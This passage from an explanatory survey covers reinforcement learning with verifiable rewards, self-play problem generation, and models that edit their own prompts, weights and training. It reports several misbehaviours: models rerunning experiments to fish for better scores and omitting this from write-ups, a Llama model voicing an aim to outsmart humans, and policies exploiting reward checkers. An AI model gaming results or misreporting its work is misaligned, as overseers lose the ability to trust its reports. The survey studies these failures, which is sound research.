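*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to training that pushes the model to recall stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to clipping, the limit on how far an update may move a token's probability. Under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. The paper also notes that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to prompt format, so an unusual prompt can lower the starting score and make later gains look larger.

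*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found another way that the prompt matters. It gave an OLMo-2 model strings of random tokens and random rewards, and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper argues that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates then sometimes reinforce.

These explanations may all be partly right. A higher score from a Qwen mathematics model is therefore weak evidence that a new RLVR method works. A convincing experiment would include random rewards as a control and test models from another family. Memorization is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek's results, since R1 also solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training.

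### New mathematical proofs

Proofs from late 2026 show that models can do more than repeat proofs from their training text, since nobody had found these proofs before. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. In November, the company released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2.

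The proofs show that trained models can produce new results, but not which stage of training made this possible. OpenAI's base models had improved rapidly that year, and its finished models also benefited from post-training and from the computing power spent on each problem. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require giving the base model the same problems and a comparable number of attempts. The proofs also fit the view that RLVR makes existing skills more reliable, since a long proof may combine many familiar steps in an order nobody had tried.

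### From mathematics to code and agents

For a program, the checker runs tests. DeepSeek trained R1 on 17,000 algorithm problems and 8,000 bugs from real software projects. The tests for many contest problems were not public, so a model wrote code to generate new tests. DeepSeek kept the tests that accepted known correct programs and rejected known faulty ones.

Such checkers make mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, tests tend to accept faulty programs, while answer checkers tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". If a checker wrongly accepts a share a of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones, and these errors are random, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

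J = 1 − a − b

A checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones leaves 90% of the signal, but training can work with much less. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves only 20% of the signal (J = 0.2). Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so this tolerance depends on the model. Errors that the policy can learn to exploit are more dangerous than random ones.

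With agents, the "solution" is a series of actions, such as searching for documents, editing files and running commands. A program checks the final result, and the reward applies to the whole series. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information in this way. The better of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the original. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the model gained a new ability, but the trained agent can do better with far fewer attempts.

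The main difficulty with software tasks is the time they take. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took so long. Its R1 model solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, compared with 42.0% for its ordinary chat model. Lambert shows figures from a 2026 training run at Microsoft in which a typical mathematics or science problem took seven minutes and one turn, while a typical software task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. A single reward at the end gives little information about which of those 249 turns were mistakes.

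### Fields without a checker

Many tasks, such as writing essays, have no answer key. DeepSeek used a reward model for these, and in one experiment the reward model's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming. The company therefore relied more on supervised examples for writing and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

Other fields have right answers that are hard to recognise automatically. On general science questions, rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers, compared with 86% to 93% in mathematics. A model that compares an answer with a reference can help when the answer is a phrase or a sentence, but Guo and colleagues found this less suitable for long texts. In medicine or business, the outcome of a decision may take years to appear and may depend on many other things.

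DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct. The proof checker Lean can now check each step of a proof written in its formal language. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem, so a model can earn a reward for proving the wrong theorem.

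## Models that set their own problems

In RLVR, a program provides the rewards, but people still have to supply the problems. In 2025, several research groups trained models to write problems as well as solve them, following the example of two DeepMind programs that played the board game Go.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo learned from human games and then improved by self-play, in which copies of a program play each other. Its successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman strength without any human games (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026, *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models*).

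Every game of Go has a clear winner. The rules also never change, so a program can play millions of legal games without anyone preparing material. The program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. This helps it learn, because a beginner who faces only champions loses every game and can't tell from the results which moves were better.

Language has none of these advantages. No rulebook even determines whether a question makes sense. Problems don't get harder as the model improves, the way an opponent in self-play does, so somebody has to keep adjusting their difficulty. SPIN, which trains a model against its own earlier answers, avoids the issue by taking its questions and preferred answers from a fixed dataset.

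### Code problems in Absolute Zero

In May 2025, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, got much of what Go offers by limiting the problems to short Python programs. One model plays two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them, and Python checks the results. Each problem hides either a program, its input or its output. Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3, so that an input of 4 gives 11:

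- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and has to find an input. Any input that produces 11 counts as correct.
- In induction, it sees some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests the program on pairs that the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes only a program and an input. Python runs the program to get the output, so the reference answer is right even if the proposer could not have worked it out. Python also rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. To encourage variety, the prompt includes some of the proposer's earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one. The first training run began with a single example, a program that returns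 its input unchanged.

The solver earns a point for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, then

proposer's reward = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, otherwise 1 − s

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns the proposer 0.875, and one that it gets right seven times earns 0.125. A problem that is trivial or apparently impossible earns nothing.

Training raised the average score on programming and mathematics tests by 5.7 points for a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for the 7-billion version and 13.2 points for the 14-billion version. The 7-billion model averaged 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-written problems averaged 48.6. On the mathematics tests alone, three of the four models trained on human-written mathematics problems scored higher than the 7-billion model.

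Zhao and colleagues also stress that the training carried over well from code to mathematics, where the same model gained 15.2 points. Six models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of 0.65. This comparison is uneven, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0 in mathematics, close to the 39.1 that the self-trained model reached. The two that started from the same coder model as Absolute Zero gained about four points, so the advantage remains but is smaller.

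Training the proposer had a small effect. When the researchers trained the solver but only prompted the proposer, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the induction problems had a larger effect, lowering the average to 43.8.

A Llama model trained in this way sometimes wrote disturbing reasoning, which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment". In one case it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers report several such outputs but do not say how often they occurred or compare them with the model's outputs before training, so it is unclear whether self-play caused them.

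*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested whether Absolute Zero teaches new abilities. As in many RLVR experiments, the trained models beat the base models when given few attempts per problem but fell behind when given many. The base models' lead was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more variety than ordinary RLVR does.

### Majority votes in R-Zero

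*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes two copies of a base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turn with GRPO. Python can't check the answer to a geometry question written in English, so *R-Zero* uses majority voting, with the solver's most common answer as the label.

In each round, the challenger trains first. The solver answers each new question ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one:

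challenger's reward = 1 − 2 |p − ½| − repetition penalty

The challenger's reward for a question starts at 1 when half the answers agree and falls to 0 when they all do. The share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions is then subtracted, though the total can't fall below zero. The challenger next writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. The solver trains on these, earning a point whenever it gives the most common answer.

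The argument for 50% rests on the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. The variance is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.9, and in the theory that Huang and colleagues cite, a higher variance guarantees that the solver has more left to learn. But they measure p by how often the solver's answers agree, not how often they are correct, so an ambiguous question with two plausible readings can split the answers evenly and earn the full reward.

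Three rounds of R-Zero, using self-written questions, raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. This was almost as high as the score of about 50.6 that the same model reached through reinforcement learning on human-labelled problems. Using R-Zero first and then the human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than using the human-labelled problems alone. For the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, questions from an untrained challenger produced about two-thirds of the gain from R-Zero.

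The labels got worse as the questions got harder. In the first round, 79% of the labels matched GPT-4o's answers, compared with 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, accuracy fell from 71% to 49% over the same rounds. When one model filled both roles, its labels were less accurate from the start, and its scores peaked after a single round.

### Documents and search engines

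Reliable answers can also come from text that people wrote. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a single model again plays both roles, but the challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The reasoner has to answer without seeing the passage, so the challenger can ask about things the model does not already know.

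One passage gave the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the challenger generated a question whose answer, the Moon's diameter, was stated in the passage. Later, it generated a question about a fictional planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses. Given the moon's size and distance, the reasoner had to set up a proportion to find the distance to the star, but the answer was still a figure from the passage, the Earth's distance from the Sun.

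On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE averaged 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. It also did better than training on questions from a fixed Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The introduction also claims an advantage over standard RLVR, but the main results include no model trained on human-written problems.

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Dr. Zero*, for models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Their proposer uses the search engine to write questions that take one to four steps, or hops, to answer. A two-hop question might ask where the director of a certain film was born.

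Scoring such questions takes a lot of compute because every attempt involves several searches. With ordinary GRPO, the proposer would write four questions from each starting prompt and the solver would attempt each one four times, making 20 runs if writing a question also counts as a run. Dr. Zero cuts this to six, with one question and five attempts, and compares each question's reward with those of other questions that have the same number of hops.

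The supervised baseline, Search-R1, was trained on human-written questions and answers. Each score is the share of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over seven datasets.

| Model | Untrained, with retrieved passages | Search-R1 | Dr. Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.270 | 0.327 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.304 | 0.384 | 0.372 |

The smaller Dr. Zero model scored higher than Search-R1 on all three one-hop datasets but lower on all four multi-hop datasets. Questions written by the model therefore seem to replace human-written questions well for simple look-ups, but less well for longer searches.

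### Choosing the difficulty

All four methods reward the problem-writer for difficulty, but they differ in how much difficulty earns the highest reward. The table applies each formula to a problem that the solver attempts eight times, leaving out penalties and rewards for format. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so at least one of the eight attempts always counts as correct.

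| Correct answers out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE | Dr. Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Absolute Zero and Dr. Zero give the highest reward for problems that the solver can barely solve, while R-Zero and SPICE give it for those the solver gets right half the time. When Liu and colleagues tried three of these rewards within SPICE, SPICE's own gave an average score of 44.9, R-Zero's gave 43.6 and Absolute Zero's gave 40.7. But when Chae and colleagues used a reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate in Absolute Zero, final accuracy fell by 2%.

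The source of the answers may explain the difference. Running a Python program gives the right output however hard the program is, but an answer taken from a document can be wrong. A question with a wrong answer looks hard because correct attempts are marked wrong, so rewarding the hardest questions also rewards mistakes. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce the number of incorrect or ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

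### Gains on different base models

Liu and colleagues ran three of the methods on four base models. The OctoThinker models are Llama models with extra training on reasoning text. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning.

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
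| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

Here the weaker OctoThinker models gained the most, whereas Zhao and colleagues had found larger gains for stronger models. In their work, Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points it gained from human-written problems.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers test the base model. Three papers, including *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), measured R-Zero on the same seven mathematics benchmarks.

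| Measured by | Qwen3-4B, before → after | Gain | OctoThinker-3B, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 42.6 → 49.9 | 7.4 | 26.6 → 29.3 | 2.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40.3 → 45.0 | 4.7 | 18.5 → 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Li and colleagues | 46.2 → 49.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 → 28.3 | 3.4 |

Starting scores for the same two base models differed by about six to eight points between papers. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 72.6 in one paper and 88.6 in another, probably because the prompts and the methods for extracting answers differed. As in the experiments with random rewards, a low starting score can make later gains look larger, so comparisons between methods within one paper are more informative than the size of any gain.

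### What "zero data" leaves out

The titles of *Absolute Zero* and *R-Zero* both include the phrase "zero data", which in practice means that nobody supplied problems or answers for the last stage of training. The base models had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, including a great deal of mathematics and code. Dr. Zero and *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) start from models that have also been instruction-tuned. *Language Self-Play* roughly matched reinforcement learning on existing prompts.

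People also wrote the instructions for the model that writes the problems. R-Zero's prompt specifies a competition problem, lists the fields of mathematics to draw on, and sets a difficulty at which "fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it". Absolute Zero depends on Python, and SPICE and Dr. Zero depend on documents written by people. Song and colleagues point out this dependence in SPICE and conclude that fully self-driven improvement remains an open problem.

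Human-written test questions can influence training through the choice of when to stop. Li and colleagues report each method's best round, as measured by the benchmarks. Dr. Zero's headline score for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.372, comes from the second round, and the third scored 0.360. Without those benchmarks, a developer would not have known to keep the second-round version.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to using no data at all. It started with two models with random weights, a generator that writes programs in a tiny programming language and a learner that predicts the bytes those programs produce. The generator's reward measures how closely the update that a program's output would cause lines up with the direction in which the learner's weights have recently been moving. The researchers had first considered rewarding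 output that was hard to predict, but nothing is harder to predict than random bytes, which teach the learner nothing.

The learner's loss on real text, images and music fell predictably with more computing power, although it had trained on none of them. The loss fell much more slowly when the programs came from a fixed random distribution. The researchers still used web text and DNA sequences to choose training settings. The result is a proof of concept for prediction, but the learner is far from being a model that can answer questions.

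### How many rounds the gains last

R-Zero's gains are short-lived. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round and a 4-billion model after three. Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, and its average score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 in round ten. Dr. Zero levelled off after two or three rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes collapse after early gains as a common problem in self-play and tries to prevent it by detecting questions that repeat the same underlying reasoning. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) brings back a small amount of human guidance.

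Li and colleagues' R-Quest has produced the longest-lasting gains so far. They first train the solver to reject questions that have no proper answer, such as those with missing or contradictory conditions. During self-play, the challenger loses reward for questions that the solver rejects in most of its attempts. A frozen copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others from the batch, and the challenger earns nothing if any of them is the same kind of problem. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch is the same kind of problem, and about a 6% chance if 30% is.

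R-Quest scored higher than R-Zero's best in all ten rounds and reached its own best score, 51.9, in the last. In most rounds, at least 95% of its questions were valid, compared with about half of R-Zero's in round ten. The method depends on a stronger model at the start, because GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the questions that taught the solver what to reject. That preparation alone raised the score by less than a point, so most of the improvement came from the self-play that followed. Li and colleagues ran the ten-round test on only one small model, and because its best score came in the final round, they did not find out when the gains would stop.

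## Models that edit their own memory, weights and training

In self-play, a model supplies its own problems, but a training program written by people still determines how the model changes. Other methods give the model some control over those changes. It may write notes for later attempts, write the data for its next fine-tuning, alter its weights directly or propose a new way to train.

Such methods can produce a better model, which answers more questions correctly, or a better improver, which achieves more the next time it works on a model. If each round of editing adds 5 points to some score, ten rounds add 50 points. If each round also makes the improver 10% more effective, the gains are 5, 5.5, 6.05 and so on, and ten rounds add about 80 points. Hopes and fears about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, depend on improvers becoming more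 effective in this way.

### Notes and instructions

A model's answer depends on its prompt as well as its weights, and the prompt is easy to change. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, the model writes a note about what went wrong after a failed attempt, then tries again with the note in its prompt. If a program crashed on an empty list, the model might write a reminder to handle that case first. The weights stay the same, and the note helps only with that problem.

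Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, wanted lessons that carry over to new problems, so they trained a model to write them. Their method, LSE, uses two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One answers questions. The other, the editor, sees ten of those answers alongside the correct ones and rewrites a block of instructions in the first copy's prompt. For questions about a database, useful instructions might explain what an obscure column means. If R(c) is the accuracy with instructions c, then

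editor's reward = R(new instructions) − R(old instructions)

An edit that raises accuracy from 30% to 60% gets a reward of 0.3, and one that lowers it from 80% to 70% gets -0.1. A reward based only on final accuracy would rank the harmful edit higher, at 0.7 against 0.6. GRPO also corrects for the starting point, by comparing several edits of the same instructions, but a version of LSE trained with GRPO scored 63.0% on database questions, compared with 67.3% for the original. Chen and colleagues think subtracting the old accuracy gives a less noisy signal.

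In use, the program keeps every version of the instructions and can return to an earlier one. When it always continued from the latest version, accuracy in one run fell from 56% to below 30% and never recovered.

| Editor | Database queries, % correct | General knowledge, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 67.6 |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 62.2 | 71.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 65.2 | 72.5 |
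| Qwen3-4B trained with LSE | 67.3 | 73.3 |

The same 4-billion-weight model answered the questions in every row, so the table compares only the editors. Their scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of 25 rounds on the same 50 problems per subject that guided the search. This affects all the editors alike, but it makes a lead of 0.8 points over GPT-5 on general knowledge weak evidence. The editor also raised the accuracy of a different model, one specialised in database queries, from 57.7% to 64.4%, which is a better sign that it learned a real skill.

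The edited instructions remain after the task, but both models' weights stay fixed, so the editor does not improve with use. Chen and colleagues also had to train a separate editor for each type of task.

Some general-purpose models now also learn from practice. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a data insight by Ou at Epoch AI, reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten plays of a board game.

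### Fine-tuning data written by the model

Instructions take up space in the prompt, and the model has to process them every time. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had the model put new information into its weights instead. In their method, SEAL, the model receives new material, such as an encyclopedia passage, and writes a "self-edit", which may restate the passage as a list of consequences or specify settings for the training run. Supervised fine-tuning on the self-edit produces an updated model, which answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards self-edits that lead to good scores. Accuracy on these questions was 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passages alone and 47.0% with SEAL.

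Restating a fact seems to help because a model that has learned it from only one sentence can often repeat it but not use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested this by writing invented facts into Qwen3 models. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting a fact and using it from 27.4 points to 5.4.

SEAL's updates are lasting, and so is any damage they do. The model's accuracy on earlier passages declined as it made successive self-edits. The reward measures only how well the model learns the current passage, not whether it retains older knowledge. *Denser ≠ Better* tested one method of training a model on its own outputs and found that it made the model specialise faster but did not prevent forgetting. Some researchers had hoped that this kind of training would reduce forgetting.

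SEAL is also expensive to train, because scoring a single self-edit requires a fine-tuning run and a test of the resulting model.

### Training on the question at hand

Forgetting matters less if the changes to a model's weights are temporary. In test-time training, a model updates its weights for the problem it is solving. TTRL, from 2025, applies reinforcement learning to questions that have no answer key and, like R-Zero, rewards each answer that matches the majority vote. Chen and colleagues group TTRL with methods that use compute on individual problems and do not apply what the model learns to other problems.

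QueST, which Song and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does not use the vote. For each question, the model first writes five related problems and solves them. For example, when asked to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), it included (9 − 4x) + (6x − 11) among the new expressions to simplify. The program trains a small set of added weights on the five solutions, usually for ten steps, and the model then answers the original question. Each question starts with fresh added weights, so no training carries over from the previous one.

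QueST raised average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks by 5.8 to 7.2 points across six models. The gain is somewhat surprising, since nothing checks the five solutions. Part of it may come from correcting low starting scores. The 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model scored only 24.7 before QueST, well below the 36.6 of the 4-billion-weight version, which suggests that the test settings lowered its score. QueST also beat majority voting while generating fewer tokens, but the token count excludes the computation needed to update the weights.

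Neither method helps much when every attempt fails for a reason the model can't identify. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* uses the feedback from those failures, such as an error message. The model with the feedback in its prompt acts as the teacher, and the same model without the feedback learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. The training algorithm, SDPO, comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which presents it as a way to learn more from each attempt than a single reward allows.

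### Editing weights without gradients

All these weight updates use gradients. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) blocked gradients and had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, edit its weights with code it wrote itself. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice problems. It could then run Python on its weights up to 200 times. It could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or read its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

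In one session, the model compared its hidden states for answers that finished with those for answers that ran out of tokens. It called the difference an "excessive reasoning" direction and weakened it slightly in one layer. For a weight matrix W and a direction u of length 1, the edit is

W ← W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W

This removes 5% of the matrix's output along u, so a component of 2.0 becomes 1.9. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

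The largest gain came from a simpler edit in another series of sessions. The model added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of a certain type, and its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. Fan and colleagues measured this on 490 mathematics problems that had not appeared in any session. The original and edited models each answered every problem eight times, with matching random seeds and a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001).

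The edit probably helped the model finish its answers rather than teaching it new mathematics. Fewer answers ran out of tokens, and in one example the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. A rule that interrupts such loops might fix some of the same answers. Still, the model found a useful change to its own weights, and the change is lasting and requires no extra computation per answer.

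Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over eight consecutive sessions. In five of them, the model withdrew its edit after a check on held-out problems, and each of the other three edits replaced the one before. But every session started from the original weights, so the model making the edits was no better in the eighth session than in the first. This makes the sequence closer to eight attempts at one task than to eight rounds of self-improvement.

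In a separate test, the researchers replaced eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which cut the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model located the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, but also altered 19 healthy matrices. With all these changes, accuracy recovered to 33.0%. Applying only the change to the faulty matrix brought it to 55.0%.

Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise and broke themselves. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger, though they compared only four sizes and very few sessions.

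### Changing how the next model learns

A model can also work on the process that produces its training data. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, did this for long research tasks without an answer key, such as testing a share-trading strategy on past prices. Their method, MASS, uses one model, Qwen3.6-27B, in every role:

1. The model writes a workflow that divides a task among copies of itself and states what each copy must report back.
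2. The copies do the work. The model compares the result with the best so far and revises the workflow.
3. The best workflow runs several times, and the model ranks the results in a tournament.
4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on records of the top-ranked runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt, so that it learns to organise the work unprompted.
5. The new model takes over all the roles in the next cycle.

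Outside judge models preferred the new model's work to the original's in 53.9% of comparisons on three unseen tasks after one cycle, and in 69.9% after two. On four public research benchmarks, the score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's. A model can raise this ratio without scoring higher, since getting the same score with 20% fewer tokens multiplies it by 1.25.

The model also got better at making improvements. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 73% to 93%, and it found good workflows sooner, even though it had trained only on records of solving tasks. These gains are more direct evidence of a better improver than a higher benchmark score would be.

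*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* trains a model specifically to propose changes to the training of other, small language models, such as a different optimiser or architecture. The ideal reward would be the measured drop in the small model's loss, but one training run can take about 45 GPU-hours, and reinforcement learning would need about 25,600 runs, at a cost of more than $16 million. The method, LM2LM, instead has GPT-6 Sol predict each result, using a prompt that contains the records of 100 real experiments.

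A policy can learn to exploit such a predictor, as it can a reward model. The researchers therefore paused training three times, ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the true results to the records. Without these corrections, the predictor's accuracy at ranking two proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance. The predictor overestimated the gain from one optimiser change so much that this change grew from 30% to 79% of the proposals for one model family, then fell to 8% after the first correction.

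On held-out tasks with left-to-right models, proposals from the trained Qwen3.8-27B lowered the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. The untrained Qwen model's proposals raised the loss by 0.008. When GPT-6 Sol had the records of 300 experiments in its prompt, the trained Qwen model beat it in only 52% of cases, so the Qwen model's higher average came mostly from larger wins. About 39% of the trained Qwen model's proposals still made the small models worse.

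LM2LM produced a better improver, but it works on other models. The researchers did not use its proposals to train the next proposer, and a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, turned them into working code.

### Automating AI research

AI companies already use their models for much of this work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one standard test, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small model. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

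Claude agents also did well on a research problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two people closed 23% of the performance gap between a model trained with weak supervision and one trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic says that AI has not yet reached recursive self-improvement, and sees the largest remaining gap in judgement about which goals to pursue.

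Some self-improvement makes a model cheaper to run without making it more capable. 程 (2026), in *OpenAI公布GPT-5.6自进化秘籍！翁荔被曝回归*, reports that OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to optimise the low-level GPU programs behind its services, which cut serving costs by 20%. The savings can pay for more experiments, which may speed up research.

Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a human-devised method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

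Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check every result, which removes much of the benefit of automation. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it appeared to have learned SDPO from its training data and had partly rebuilt it.

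The test is hard, since SDPO is a published success and most human research projects never produce one. It also covers only one invention. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, but notes that agents make progress where success is easy to verify. These results may soon be out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

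### A better model or a better improver

| Method | What changes | What remains after the task | Evidence of a better improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | Notes in the prompt | Nothing | None |
| LSE | Instructions in the prompt | The edited instructions | The trained editor beats the untrained one |
| SEAL | Weights, through self-written data | The updated weights | Training leads to more useful self-edits |
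| TTRL | Weights, through majority votes | The updated weights, if the developer keeps them | None |
| QueST | Temporary added weights | Nothing | None |
| Direct weight editing | Chosen weights | The edited weights | None, since each session starts afresh |
| MASS | Workflows, then weights | The retrained model | Better judging and faster search over two cycles |
| LM2LM | The proposer's weights | The trained proposer | Better proposals for other models |

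There is good evidence that models can improve their own performance on tasks, and decent evidence that training can make a model better at making improvements. But in LSE, SEAL and LM2LM, people designed that training, and the improved model did not train its successor.

MASS is the exception, though whether its second cycle added more than its first depends on the comparison. In one, the win rate rose about 4 points above an even split in the first cycle and another 16 in the second, as one would expect if the improver were getting better. In another, Lee and colleagues found that a first-cycle model beat the original 68.3% of the time, and measured from there, the second cycle added almost nothing. A clearer test would give the old and new improvers the same starting model and the same computing power, then compare how much each one improves it.

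## Why self-training loops stall or go wrong

Most self-training loops improve a model for a few rounds, then stop helping or make it worse. A model that trains on its own output receives no new text, so any gain must come from something else. Usually, the model improves because it can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this difference into a number. A model writes many answers, judges each one and discards those it rejects. Then

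gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose a model generates 100 answers to a problem, half of them right, and then accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It keeps 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so accuracy is 67% among the kept answers, up from 50% among all 100. The gap is the difference, 17 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and fine-tuning on the accepted answers would not make the model more accurate. The relative gap is the gap divided by the room for improvement, here 17/50, or about a third.

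The researchers tested 21 base models on GSM8K word problems, with 128 answers per question. When the models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose from about zero for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15% for the largest, with one dip. The absolute gains were only a few points. The gap widened when a stronger model judged the answers and narrowed when a stronger model wrote them, presumably because the stronger writer's remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

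On trivia questions the gap was below one point for every model. A Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of them correctly, but judging its own answers hardly helped, because a model that hasn't learned a fact gets no further evidence from looking at its answer again.

Filtering raised the same Qwen-2 model's accuracy on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles from 9% to 26%. Most of the other models gained nothing, even though Sudoku should be an ideal case because a finished grid is much easier to check than to produce. Checking a grid still takes some careful reasoning, and Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training but few checked Sudokus.

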